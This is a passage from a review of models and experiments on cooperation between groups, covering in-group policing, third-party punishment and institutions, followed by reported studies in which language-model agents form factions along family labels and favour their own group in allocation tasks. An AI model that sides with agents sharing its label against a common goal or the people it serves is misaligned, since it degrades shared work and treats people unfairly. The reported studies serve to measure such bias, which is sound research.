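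Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*, object that this result depends on agents giving aid only within their local group. If agents also meet outsiders when giving aid, those outsiders can refuse to aid anyone who contributes only locally. In their own model, from *The evolution of universal cooperation*, agents aid only those who contribute the same way they do. With two groups and random aid partners, universal contributors took over when aid gave the recipient 7 points and took 1 from the giver. When the recipient gained only 2.5 points, selfish agents took over, although local cooperation could survive if aid stayed within groups.

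In the five-group example, a group gains 1.4 points per member by switching. If giving aid takes 1 point from the giver and adds 3 to the recipient, a member loses 2 points for each exchange of aid that breaks down. By this rough calculation, the objection holds, and switching brings no net gain, only if at least 70 percent of aid would otherwise cross group lines. If the recipient gains 7 points, the threshold is about 23 percent.

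In *Reply to Gross et al*, Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) answer that they deliberately kept aid within the local group, because a local group consists of the people one deals with most. They add that local contributors can take over if roughly a quarter of an agent's exchanges of aid are with like-minded peers. But that figure comes from varying how many members of a local group have switched while all aid stays within the group, so it does not show how much aid from outsiders would prevent the switch. They acknowledge that the two situations differ. They regard the two models as complementary and dispute only which conditions are realistic.

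Gross and colleagues' experiment suggests that people are less loyal to the small group than Schnell and Muthukrishna's model predicts. Participants played 20 rounds in two groups of four. A local contribution produced a benefit of 2 points and a universal one 3. When participants could give aid only to insiders, they had an estimated 52 percent chance of contributing universally, although switching to the local good should have been to their advantage (2 is more than 3 divided by 2). When half of their partners for aid were outsiders, that chance rose to 73 percent, and participants gave more aid to universal contributors than to local ones. However, 20 rounds may be too few for local loyalty to take over, and for many people, far fewer than half of their encounters are with outsiders.

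## Groups that punish their own members

Masuda's agents help outsiders because refusing would damage their standing in their own group. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin had earlier based a theory of ethnic peace on a similar mechanism. They point out that peace between ethnic groups is far more common than large-scale violence, and they give two explanations for how it lasts where the state does not maintain it. One is in-group policing, in which each group punishes its own members for wronging outsiders. The other is fear that any wrong will set the two groups against each other.

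### The matching game

In Fearon and Laitin's model, each member of two equally large groups meets a random partner every round. The partner is from the other group with probability p, the mixing rate. The two play a prisoner's dilemma once, of which the donation game is a special case.

Agents know every member of their own group and learn how each has behaved towards both insiders and outsiders. They recognise outsiders only by their group. An agent wronged by an outsider therefore knows only the offender's group, while members of that group know who the offender was.

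An agent that refuses to help an outsider saves c. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens next and on the discount factor δ, the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one.

In the spiral equilibrium, one refusal ends all help between the groups. Each agent then loses b − c whenever it would have exchanged help with an outsider. If the breakdown is permanent, agents do better to help as long as

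c ≤ p(b − c) · δ/(1 − δ).

In the policing equilibrium, the victim's group carries on as before. The offender's group refuses to help the offender in the next round, though the offender must still help its own members. It loses b if it meets an insider, which happens with probability 1 − p, so it does better to help the outsider in the first place if

c ≤ δ(1 − p)b.

The same condition ensures that the offender accepts its punishment. If the offender refused to help the insider who punishes it, it would save c again but face another round of punishment.

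Larson, in *A Failure to Communicate*, gives the policing condition for a more general game, in which mutual cooperation earns 1, exploiting a cooperator earns α and being exploited earns −β. With one round of punishment and full information within groups, it becomes

δ ≥ max(α − 1, β) / ((1 − p)(1 + β)).

When b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and a fifth of encounters are between groups, an agent saves 1 point by refusing to help an outsider. It then loses 3.6 points under the permanent spiral or 2.16 under policing, so either threat is enough to deter refusal. More contact between groups has opposite effects on the two threats, as the table shows for the same values of b, c and δ.

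| Threat | Share of encounters with outsiders at which it deters |
|---|---|
| Spiral lasting one round | at least 56% |
| Spiral lasting five rounds | at least 14% |
| Permanent spiral | at least 6% |
| Policing, one round of punishment | up to 63% |
| Policing, five rounds of punishment | up to about 44% |

The spiral works only if agents have enough dealings with outsiders to miss them. Policing works only if they have enough dealings with insiders.

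Longer punishments make policing harder to sustain. They deter first offences more strongly, but an agent at the start of a five-round punishment loses little by offending again, because doing so adds only one round of punishment, five rounds away.

### What happens after a mistake

People sometimes wrong an outsider by accident, or when drunk. When groups police their own members, the only consequences are that one outsider goes without help and one insider may refuse to help the offender in the next round. Under the spiral, everyone in both groups suffers.

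Suppose each group has 100 members and a fifth of encounters cross group lines. Members make 40 decisions about outsiders in total each round. If they refuse by mistake once in a thousand decisions, a spiral of retaliation starts about every 25 peaceful rounds. If the retaliation lasts five rounds, the groups stop helping each other for about a sixth of the time.

When agents err one time in a hundred, the threat of a retaliation spiral no longer deters anyone. A third of peaceful rounds contain a mistake, so peace would probably end soon anyway, and an agent that ends it deliberately saves 1 point and loses only about 0.45. Making the retaliation permanent doesn't help. This error rate hardly affects policing, under which agents still help outsiders about 99 percent of the time.

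Bhavnani and Backer (1999), in *Localized Ethnic Conflict and Genocide*, object that a little noise breaks both the spiral and the policing equilibria. This calculation supports their claim about the spiral. Noise breaks the policing equilibrium only if members of a group disagree about what happened, because a justified punishment can then look like a new offence. Larson avoids this problem by assuming that the news about each encounter includes the reason for a refusal.

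### Finding the offender

Policing depends on news reaching the insiders whom an offender will meet next. Larson replaced full information with a fixed network of contacts in each group. If z is the chance that the offender's next insider partner has heard about the offence, the condition for one round of punishment becomes

c ≤ δ(1 − p)zb.

Whether the whole group can be trusted depends on the member with the lowest z. Larson compares two groups of six in which news travels one link per round. In the first group, five members are all linked to each other and the sixth is linked to just one of them, for a total of 11 links. If the sixth member cheats an outsider, only one of its five possible partners knows, so z is 0.2. The second group is a ring with only six links, but each member has two contacts, so z is 0.4. With b = 5 and the other values as before, the ring deters all its members,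 while the first group fails to deter its sixth member despite having more links.

When some members are isolated enough, full cooperation may be impossible. Most members then cooperate while a few cheat, mainly at the expense of outsiders. *Informal Governance with Incomplete Networks* (2017) likewise finds that peripheral members keep cheating, and that a shock can make a group fall from high cooperation to a lower level. Longer punishments are justified only when news spreads slowly, because they give more insiders time to hear about the offence before the punishment ends.

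The political scientist Ashutosh Varshney has argued that civic ties across ethnic lines help to prevent violence. Larson (2016), in *Interethnic conflict and the potential dangers of cross-group ties*, identifies an exception. Where groups keep the peace by threatening coordinated retaliation, outsiders can safely target a member who spreads news slowly, provided they can tell who that is. Cross-group ties can reveal this, and the most dangerous ones connect the least embedded members of each group. The exception applies more to the spiral than to policing, because policing doesn't rely on victims to organise a response.

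### Why members would punish one another

In the basic model, members gain by punishing. A member who refuses to help an offender keeps the c points that helping would have used up and still receives the benefit b, so it earns 3 points instead of the usual 2. A member who helps an offender becomes an offender too.

Real punishers may face an angry offender or the offender's relatives. A member who loses k points by punishing will still do it if k is at most c + δ(1 − p)b, which is 3.16 points in the example. This holds only if other members notice and care when somebody fails to punish.

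Among the Turkana of Kenya, informal punishment by peers sustains participation in warfare against other ethnic groups. When Mathew (2017) presented Turkana participants with short fictional cases, they wanted to punish people who failed to punish wrongdoers, and also people who punished irresponsibly. Their stated reactions to these cases do not show how often anyone acts on such sentiments.

### Why a group would punish on behalf of outsiders

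Fearon and Laitin's conditions rule out gains from one agent changing its behaviour, but they do not stop a whole group from dropping the rule. If one group lets its members refuse to cooperate with outsiders while the other keeps punishing members who do so, the first group's members earn 3 points instead of 2 at each encounter with an outsider. Such a group could shield its offenders, or punish them lightly for show.

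The group needs a reason to fear the outsiders' response. If the other group also stops helping, both earn nothing from their encounters, and the gain from refusing to help disappears. Policing is therefore safest when backed by a threat like the spiral, or by the group reputations in Masuda's model. Outsiders must see few enough wrongs to believe that punishment works, even if they don't see the punishments themselves, and they must wait after a single wrong before retaliating.

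Medieval European merchants combined the two threats. Greif's *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* describes how merchants from different towns traded without an impartial court over both of them. Each merchant commune used its own legal institutions to discipline members who cheated outsiders, because its collective reputation was at stake. The communes also gave strangers a way to prove where they came from, so that others knew which commune to hold responsible.

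The trade that this system had fostered undermined it, and state-backed courts gradually replaced it with individual responsibility. The policing condition suggests that one reason may be that exclusion at home becomes a smaller loss as merchants do a larger share of their business with outsiders.

Governments sometimes create the collective threat deliberately by punishing a group for what one member did. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson, quoted in the news article *Collective sanctions widely realized*, defends the practice by arguing that members are well placed to identify and control a wrongdoer. In the same article, the law professor George Fletcher replies that even if people are supposed to help the authorities, this does not justify threatening all of them.

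There is less evidence for collective punishment than its defenders imply. *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* finds that the Athenians used it mainly to deter, but that encouraging groups to police themselves explains only a small subset of the cases. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023) argues that the few studies of collective liability praise mutual monitoring and mostly ignore the costs of punishing innocent members. Punishing the innocent can also weaken policing, because a member who expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to behave well or to hand over the guilty.

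### Evidence from history and experiments

Fearon and Laitin illustrate both equilibria with historical examples. One is the Ottoman empire's millet system, under which recognised religious communities ran many of their own affairs and their leaders answered to the state for their members. The examples make it plausible that groups have used both arrangements, but they test the theory only weakly. Everyone cooperates in both equilibria, so they look identical until an incident occurs. Observers can then tell them apart by checking whether the victim's group refrained from retaliating and the offender's group punished the offender.

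Bhavnani and Backer add that Fearon and Laitin never establish when a society will have one equilibrium rather than the other, apart from suggesting that small groups are more likely to police themselves. They also doubt the assumption that people know little about individual outsiders. In Rwanda and Burundi, Hutu and Tutsi lived side by side, dealt with each other often and sometimes intermarried.

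Experiments have tested parts of the mechanism. In *Sanctioning and Trustworthiness across Ethnic Groups*, Bartos and Levely (2018) had ethnically diverse participants in Afghanistan play a trust game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. Without sanctions, participants were more trustworthy towards their own ethnic group. The possibility of a sanction closed this gap by making them more trustworthy towards members of other groups, but sanctions from their own group had no such effect. The experiment did not test policing by insiders on an outsider's behalf, because only the player who had sent the money could sanction, so a co-ethnic sanction punished a wrong to an insider.

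In *Nationalism and Social Sanctioning Across Ethnic Lines*, Jeon, Johnson and Robinson (2017) varied the ethnic mix of groups near the Kenya-Tanzania border. One player divided a sum of money, and an observer could pay to punish an unfair division. Observers responded mainly to unfairness and inequality, though in Kenya the ethnic mix also affected sharing and punishment.

In the Papua New Guinea experiment that Masuda cites, people were more lenient about wrongs to outsiders. This evidence is more directly relevant, and it is discouraging. Policing can still work if the group is somewhat lenient, because the expected penalty in the numerical example is more than twice what the offender saves, but it fails if the group sees nothing wrong with the offence.

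### When groups punish members for refusing to attack

Policing within a group can also enforce violence. Fearon and Laitin concede that it could backfire if a group wanted to attack its rivals, and Bhavnani and Backer built a simulation of that case. In it, a dominant group and a rival group have 500 members each. An episode consists of up to 20 events, each involving a new sample of the population, and public messages describe the violence as local or national.

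Each member of the dominant group has a level of extremism x between 0 and 1. During national violence, members who refuse to attack risk being killed by their own side with probability m. A member then attacks with probability

x + (1 − x)m.

A moderate with x = 0.2 attacks 20 percent of the time without such a threat, but 80 percent of the time when m is 0.75. The same threat raises the attack rate of an extremist with x = 0.9 only from 90 to 97.5 percent, so it mainly increases attacks by moderates.

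In the basic version, m could take any value between 0 and 1, and episodes averaged 2,677 deaths. Average deaths rose by 14 percent when m was always at least 0.5, and by 24 percent when always at least 0.75. The direction of this result follows from the formula, and the percentages depend on invented settings, so the historical evidence is stronger. Bhavnani and Backer cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 moderate Hutu who refused to take part were killed during the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

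A group's power to discipline its members is a poor guide to how they will treat outsiders. The Turkana, for example, punish one another effectively and use that punishment to fight wars.

### Peace without indifference to groups

While policing works, every agent helps everyone, as universal cooperators would. In the payoff condition, a is zero and s is δ(1 − p)b, or 2.16 points. All of this return comes from the agent's own group, so the agent has reason to help even an outsider it dislikes or will never meet again.

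Group membership still determines who keeps records on whom and who may punish whom. If a group stops policing its own members, they have no personal record with outsiders to protect them from retaliation.

Policing can also give groups a reason to stay separate. It works best when members meet often and cannot easily leave, so leaders who want to keep order may discourage contact with outsiders. That contact is also how people would learn to judge outsiders individually.

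The arrangement works poorly for people who don't belong to exactly one group. Someone without a group has no fellow members to punish them, so others have little reason to trust them, however well they behave. If someone belongs to two groups, each may leave the punishment to the other. If this person divides their in-group encounters equally and only one group punishes, the expected penalty in the example falls from 2.16 to 1.08 points, barely more than the 1 point saved by refusing. If their encounters with outsiders also rise from 20 to 30 percent, the penalty falls below 1 point and no longer deters them.

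## Third-party punishment and enforcement by institutions

When groups police their own members, outsiders are safe only while each group keeps doing so. Agents that an offence did not harm could also punish the offender, whatever group the offender comes from. This is called third-party punishment, and it reduces the punisher's own payoff as well as the offender's. The punisher may be a neighbour acting alone or an institution such as a court.

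### The deterrence condition

Suppose enforcers punish a share d of all refusals to help, and each penalty takes F points from the offender. An agent that helps avoids an expected loss of dF, which is therefore the value of s in the payoff condition. If helping brings nothing else back, agents do better to help when

dF > c.

With c = 1 and F = 4, enforcers must punish more than a quarter of refusals. For universal cooperation, this must hold for refusals to help outsiders as well as refusals to help insiders. Outsiders may report fewer offences, because they cannot identify the offender or don't trust the enforcers, and enforcers may take their reports less seriously.

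| Victim | Refusals reported | Reports acted on | Refusals punished | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 80% | 50% | 40% | 1.6 points |
| Outsider | 50% | 40% | 20% | 0.8 points |

In this example, agents help insiders and refuse outsiders, even though the written rule is the same for everyone. Two moderate differences in treatment multiply into a large one, and the enforcement itself produces favouritism.

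A penalty of more than 5 points would deter both kinds of refusal if enforcers never punished helpers by mistake. If they wrongly punish 5 percent of agents that help an outsider, helping lowers the chance of a penalty by only 15 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 6.7 points.

### Who pays for punishment

Punishers lose something each time they punish. According to De and colleagues, agents that cooperate but leave the punishing to others therefore earn slightly more than punishers do, so punishers die out, and defectors then take over. Theorists call these non-punishing cooperators second-order free riders.

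Agents could punish those who fail to punish, but doing so also lowers their own payoff, so it needs enforcing in turn, and so on without end. Henrich and Boyd (2001) argue that a slight tendency to copy the majority can stop this regress. If nearly everyone obeys the rule and punishes violators, agents rarely need to punish non-punishers. Being willing to do so then barely lowers their payoff, so even weak conformity can preserve that willingness.

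In experiments in India and the United Kingdom, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2023) found that third parties who let an offender off risked being punished themselves. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, point out that third-party punishment seems puzzling largely because theorists assume that the punisher never meets the offender again. A punisher can also gain if future partners know its reputation and treat it better.

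### Punishment can stabilise almost any rule

Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, found that punishment can sustain cooperation in two ways. If one agent gains more from cooperation than it loses by punishing everyone else in its group, punishers can coexist with agents that cooperate only in response to punishment. If penalties are severe enough, a stricter strategy is stable, in which agents obey a rule and punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish. This strategy can stabilise any costly behaviour, even one that doesn't benefit the group.

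Punishment can also sustain favouritism. Apartheid South Africa, for example, made marriage between white and other South Africans a crime. Suppose a rule forbids helping outsiders, and enforcers catch half of all breaches and fine each offender 4 points. Helping gives the recipient b = 3 points and takes c = 1 point from the helper. If helping outsiders raises an agent's chance of being helped in return by 50 percentage points, the agent gains 0.5 points on average without the fine. The expected fine of 2 points turns this into a loss of 1.5. Agents that dislike the rule will still enforce it if they lose 1 point by punishing but face the same expected fine for failing to punish.

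Enforcement promotes universal cooperation only if the enforced rule protects everyone, and competition between groups does not reliably favour such rules. Henrich and Boyd suggest that groups with cooperative rules can prosper and spread those rules to others. But a group gains most from a rule that makes its members help each other. If the rule also makes them help a neighbouring group that gives nothing back, the group is at the same disadvantage as universal cooperators who live next to ethnocentric agents.

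Outside threats can strengthen enforcement without making the rule any fairer. In a model by De and colleagues, dangers such as famine or invasion reduce every agent's basic income of 30 points. By the model's formula, an extra point adds about seven times as much to reproductive success at an income of 10 as at 30. Differences between strategies therefore have larger effects under threat, and both cooperation and punishment of defectors increased as the threat grew.

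### Strong ties and low mobility

*High strength-of-ties and low mobility enable the evolution of third-party punishment* (Roos, Gelfand and colleagues, 2014) examines when third-party punishers can spread without a further layer of penalties. The model places 1,000 agents on a small-world network. Two agents play a cooperation dilemma in which a contributor gives up 1 point. An uninvolved observer can then give up 1 point to take 3 from a player.

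Each agent has one rule for playing and another for punishing. As a player, it always cooperates, always defects or acts as an opportunist. Opportunists check their neighbours' reputations as punishers and choose the action that should earn more. As an observer, an agent punishes only defectors, only cooperators, everyone or nobody. Agents tend to copy successful neighbours and try a random strategy 1 percent of the time.

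Roos and colleagues varied the strength of ties between agents and the agents' mobility. They defined the strength of ties as one divided by an agent's number of neighbours, because an agent with few neighbours interacts with each of them more often. Mobility was the chance per generation that an agent swapped places with another agent chosen at random. They averaged 100 runs of 5,000 generations each. Agents that punished only defectors became common when ties were strong and mobility was low, and cooperation rose with them.

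The opportunists explain much of this result. In a donation game with the same penalty, an opportunist does better to help if more than a third of its possible observers punish refusals. That means two punishers among four neighbours, or seven among 20. A small cluster of punishers can therefore make a tightly knit neighbourhood cooperate. The punishers are among those who benefit most, and others copy them because they earn more than defectors elsewhere. When agents move often, such clusters break up, and a punisher that arrives among strangers reduces its own payoff by punishing, without enough support to change their behaviour.

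Punishment in this model is ultimately self-interested, so it need not protect outsiders. The model has no tags, but the same reasoning suggests that in a segregated population, a punisher would gain by deterring offences in its own neighbourhood, where most possible victims share its tag, and would gain little by protecting outsiders who live elsewhere.

### The conflict over mobility

Low mobility helps third-party punishers, but in De and colleagues' model of mobile agents with memory it also helped favouritism. Making a population more mobile could therefore weaken favouritism but also remove the punishers who might have enforced a universal rule.

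It is unclear how serious this conflict is. Neither model combines tags, memory of individuals and third-party punishment. Their rates of movement are also hard to compare, because agents imitate their neighbours in one model and breed and die in the other. Some intermediate rate may be high enough to break up groups and low enough to keep punishers together, but these models cannot show that.

Agents in both models move at random. In *Individual mobility promotes punishment in evolutionary public goods games* (Cong, Zhao and colleagues, 2017), punishers instead choose between leaving and staying to punish defectors. When punishing greatly reduced the punisher's own payoff, punishers survived best with a moderate tendency to leave, presumably because they could avoid places where punishment was unlikely to succeed.

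Evidence from people is mixed. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* reports that participants paid less to punish a partner if they thought other people could easily find new partners. This fits Roos and colleagues' prediction, but the association was weak (a coefficient of −0.14 among 487 participants) and the punishers were the victims themselves rather than third parties. Kamei and colleagues' results point the other way. They found stronger third-party enforcement in the United Kingdom than in India, where kinship ties are tighter. This comparison can't settle the question, because the two countries differ in too many other ways and loose kinship is not the same as high mobility.

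Movement may also change which rule people enforce. *Free mobility across group boundaries promotes intergroup cooperation* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could reward others for cooperating within their group or between groups. Compared with participants whose movement was restricted, those who could move freely had 78 percent lower odds of rewarding cooperation within the group, and those who had to move had 82 percent lower odds. They rewarded cooperation between groups instead. The experiment used rewards, so it does not show that mobile people would pay to punish, but it suggests that mobility could lead people to enforce a more inclusive rule, even if they enforce rules less.

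### Individual punishers and a funded institution

An institution can pay its enforcers, who then don't have to live among the agents they deter. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) compared such an institution with punishment by individuals. In their model, five agents can each join a project or stay out and earn 1 point. Each participant decides whether to contribute 1 point, which the project triples and divides among the other participants.

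Peer punishers contribute to the project and then pay 0.7 points for each free rider they fine. Pool punishers also contribute, but pay 0.7 points into a punishment fund before the project starts, even if no one free rides. The fund can also fine agents that contribute to the project but not to the fund. The table gives the long-run results for a population of 100 in which agents always copy whoever earns more and rarely try anything new.

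| Punishers in the model | Are agents fined for not punishing? | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Peer only | Either way | 94% peer punishers |
| Pool only | No | 14% pool punishers |
| Pool only | Yes | Almost all pool punishers |
| Both | No | 95% peer punishers |
| Both | Yes | Almost all pool punishers |

A punishment fund is more stable than peer punishment because payments to it are visible, so anyone who has not paid can be identified even when there are no free riders. Under peer punishment, when everyone contributes to the project, nobody can tell an agent that would punish free riders from one that never would. Agents that would never punish can then multiply by chance until free riders return.

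This stability lowers payoffs. If everyone contributes, peer punishers have nobody to punish and earn 2 points each, while pool punishers earn 1.3. An agent that stays out earns 1 point, so the fund takes 70 percent of what agents gain from working together.

Neither kind of punisher became established when agents had to take part, because free riders took over and a few punishers among them only lost points. When agents could leave, they left as free riding spread, because staying out earned more than a project without contributors. Cooperation could then restart among the few that came back, which gave punishers repeated chances to become established. This reliance on the option to leave is a serious limit for relations between groups that cannot avoid each other.

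### How a majority could capture the institution

Sigmund and colleagues do not model how agents set up the fund or who supervises its enforcers. Like publicly funded judges of reputation, enforcers may take bribes. A group can also capture an institution openly by changing its rule.

Suppose a majority of 80 percent controls the institution, partners meet at random, and each agent has one chance per round to give help and one to receive it. Help gives the recipient b = 3 points and takes c = 1 point from the helper. Under a universal rule, everyone earns 2 points per round before any deduction for enforcement. The majority then changes the rule so that everyone must help its members and nobody has to help the minority. Each majority member now earns 2.2 points, because it keeps the 1 point it used to give up in the fifth of its decisions that involve the minority. Each minority member ends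 the round with −0.8 points, because it still has to help the majority but receives no help.

The right to leave can protect the minority. If its members withdraw and the majority cannot replace them as partners, the majority earns only 1.6 points, less than under the universal rule. The right gives no protection if the majority can easily find other partners or the minority has nowhere to go. An institution that its members can leave is easier to establish in Sigmund and colleagues' model, and in this example it is also harder to capture.

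### Punishment when reputations are incomplete

Enforcers also need to know whom to punish. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) added punishment to the reputation models. An agent can help its partner, refuse to help, or punish. A punisher gives up α of its own payoff to reduce the partner's by β. The partner's reputation can be good, bad or unknown.

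Let q be the chance that a partner's reputation is known. If agents help good and unknown partners and refuse bad ones, cooperation can be stable when qb > c. If they punish bad partners instead, it can be stable when q(b + β) exceeds both c and α, because a bad reputation brings a penalty as well as a loss of help. With b = 3, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 4, reputations must be known more than about 33 percent of the time without punishment, but only more than about 14 percent of the time with it.

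Punishment reduces payoffs very little in this case, because the threat alone is enough to keep everyone cooperating and agents rarely have a bad reputation. Agents with no known record receive help, which should benefit outsiders, since groups usually know less about them. But an agent that could discard its record at will would always count as unknown and escape punishment.

Punishment does not help with every kind of poor information. Kim and Murase compare their results with earlier ones:

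| Problem | Does cooperation need a higher b/c? | Does punishment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Some acts go unseen and the old reputation stays | No | Unnecessary |
| Some reputations are unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Observers mistake a refusal for help | Yes | Yes |
| Observers assign the wrong reputation | Yes | No |
| Agents fail to help when they mean to | Yes | No |

Punishment helps when poor information lets offenders escape, but it does harm when that information also gives cooperative agents a bad reputation, because agents then keep punishing each other. With the values above, each punishment destroys 4.5 points in total, while each act of help creates 2. Average earnings fall below zero once agents treat more than 31 percent of their partners as bad.

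Groups with separate records could easily exceed this level. Four groups that use stern judging refuse to help in about 37.5 percent of encounters. By a rough calculation, replacing those refusals with punishments would lower average earnings from 1.25 points per encounter to −0.44, which is worse than if nobody helped or punished. A penalty for wronging outsiders is therefore risky until groups share their records. Kim and Murase avoid this danger by assuming that everyone agrees about reputations.

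### Third parties also take sides

Human third parties often favour their own group, even when they have nothing at stake. *Parochial altruism in humans* (Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr, 2006), which Masuda cites, reports an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which one person could share money with another, and a third could pay to punish the first. Third parties were more lenient when the victim was an outsider, whatever the offender's group. Those deciding whether to share also expected leniency from a third party of their own group, and broke the sharing norm more often when they had one.

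This bias appears early and does not require a history of conflict. Warneken, Jordan and McAuliffe (2014), in *Development of in-group favoritism in children’s third-party punishment of selfishness*, assigned children aged six and eight to new groups. Six-year-olds punished selfishness more when the offender was an outsider, and also when the victim was an insider. Eight-year-olds still punished outsiders more harshly, but the victim's group no longer affected their punishment. Part of the bias had disappeared by age eight, which suggests that people can learn to enforce a rule more evenly.

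An institution may treat victims equally even if its enforcers are biased. Suppose enforcers punish 40 percent of offences against their own group and 20 percent of offences against others, as in the first example. If half of the enforcers come from each of two groups and cases are assigned at random, they punish 30 percent of offences against either group. With a penalty of 4 points, the expected loss is 1.2 points, enough to deter offences against both groups. But if 90 percent of enforcers come from one group, they punish only 22 percent of offences against the other, and the expected loss falls to 0.88 points, which is too little to deter them. A small minority therefore needs more than its proportional share of enforcers to be protected.

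### Government institutions and in-group preference

If reliable institutions protect people in dealings with strangers, people should have less need to favour those close to them. Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Institutions, Parasites and the Persistence of In-group Preferences*, tested this idea across 122 countries, using three measures of in-group preference. People showed stronger in-group preferences where government institutions were less effective. The relationship remained after Hruschka and Henrich controlled for world region and the threat from infectious disease, which is the main cause of in-group preference according to a rival theory.

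This is consistent with the deterrence condition, but it is weak evidence that institutions reduce favouritism. Favouritism may also weaken institutions, since officials who favour relatives and friends make a government less effective. Hruschka and Henrich tried to check for this, but a comparison between countries cannot rule it out as an experiment could. Countries with effective governments also tend to differ in other ways. In *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* (2013), they discuss several competing explanations, including trade with strangers and religion.

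The measures do not match the models closely either. In this research, the in-group often consists of family, friends and the local community, whereas the tags in the models can divide people who live side by side. An effective government is also not necessarily impartial, since a state can collect taxes and run its courts efficiently while enforcing a rule that protects only one group.

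## Experiments that raise or lower group favouritism among AI agents

In the evolutionary models, agents follow fixed rules. A language-model agent instead reads a prompt, which may contain labels, instructions and a record of earlier rounds, and writes a reply. The experiments below do not remove agents that earn little or select strategies over generations, so they can show which conditions lead a given model to favour its group, but not whether favouritism would outcompete universal cooperation.

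Several of these experiments build on the minimal-group allocation task from psychology, which *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes. An experimenter randomly assigns people to groups with meaningless names, and each person then divides resources between a member of their own group and a member of another. People often give more to the member of their own group, even though they know only which group each recipient belongs to.

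### Voting blocs that follow labels

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested whether origin labels can split a group with a common goal. An origin label shows agents another agent's developer or model family. The groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five model families. The families were Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM, all open-weight models that anyone can download.

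The agents played two games. In Leader Election, they had 20 rounds to give one candidate at least three quarters of the votes. In Exclusion, they voted agents out one at a time, each by a majority of about two thirds, until the number remaining was no larger than the smallest family's original size. Every round, each agent voted and sent its vote, with a short message, to two others of its choice. The group succeeded or failed as a whole, and no agent gained by supporting its own family.

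Del Giudice and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment, 50 times each. Groups in the first version saw no model family names. In the second they saw every agent's true family, and in the third the names were shuffled, so a Qwen model might read that it was a Gemma agent.

To detect factions, the researchers counted how often an agent's next vote matched a vote it had just received. An algorithm used these counts, but not the agents' labels, to sort the agents into clusters that tended to agree. The researchers then scored how closely the clusters matched the labels, where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. They counted an experiment as factional only if the match was statistically reliable and agents agreed more with those who shared their label than with those who didn't.

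| What agents saw | Score in Leader Election | Score in Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No labels (compared with true families) | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names (compared with the names shown) | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

All 24 experiments with family names produced factions, and none of the 12 without them did. Colours such as teal and coral had the same effect, with scores as high as 0.95 in Exclusion, so the labels did not need any reputation attached.

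When the names were false, the factions followed the names and largely ignored the true families. The agents were poor at noticing the deception. They named their own family correctly in 35 percent of 80 answers when they had no label, and repeated a false label in 78 percent of 240 answers. The pattern also held when Del Giudice and colleagues removed Gemma from the groups, and when they gave all models the same sampling settings.

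Groups that saw true names used 30 percent more rounds on average and 55 percent more tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates. Their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. Much of that drop came from Exclusion with 12 agents, where success fell from 82.5 to 50 percent. In Leader Election with nine agents, it fell only from 100 to 96 percent. The success averages leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was almost impossible even without labels. Only 8 of 100 groups without labels succeeded, and no group with labels did.

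The design of these games may itself encourage factions. The agents had little besides the label to tell each other apart, and the instructions for Leader Election said that the winner would speak to humans for the whole group, which gave agents a reason to care who won. A third task partly addresses this concern by giving agents a better basis for choosing, since the elected leader's answer to a graduate-level science question became the group's answer. Factions still formed along the labels, and groups of nine answered 75 percent of 198 questions correctly with true labels, compared with 82 percent without.

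### Bare labels when giving is costly

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that a group label has much less effect when favouring insiders means giving something up. Eight agents formed two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided 10 points between an insider and an outsider and kept a log of the allocations that involved it. Each agent then made several separate decisions, with the log shown or withheld and the labels shown or hidden.

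An agent had to give away all 10 points in the costless version of the task but could keep some in the costly version. Chen measured favouritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's, so an 8–2 split scores 6. The main comparison covered 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, with eight societies for each model in each version. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Label alone, costless | Label alone, costly | Added by history, costless | Added by history, costly |
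|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Twelve OpenAI models showed a label effect of more than 3 points when giving was free, and in all twelve the effect shrank by about 2 to 7 points when giving was costly. History then became the main source of favouritism, adding roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. History had seemed unimportant when giving was free, partly because the label alone often pushed scores close to the maximum.

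The drop in points probably overstates the drop in bias. Suppose an agent gives the insider 80 percent of the points it gives away. It scores 6 if it gives away all 10 points, but only 2.4 if it gives away 4. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, so they had fewer points to divide unequally. With a history, nearly all models kept 2.8 points or fewer, which could by itself raise the score again. Some of the shift from labels to history may therefore reflect a change in how much agents gave rather than in whom they preferred.

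### Favouritism that copies observed conduct

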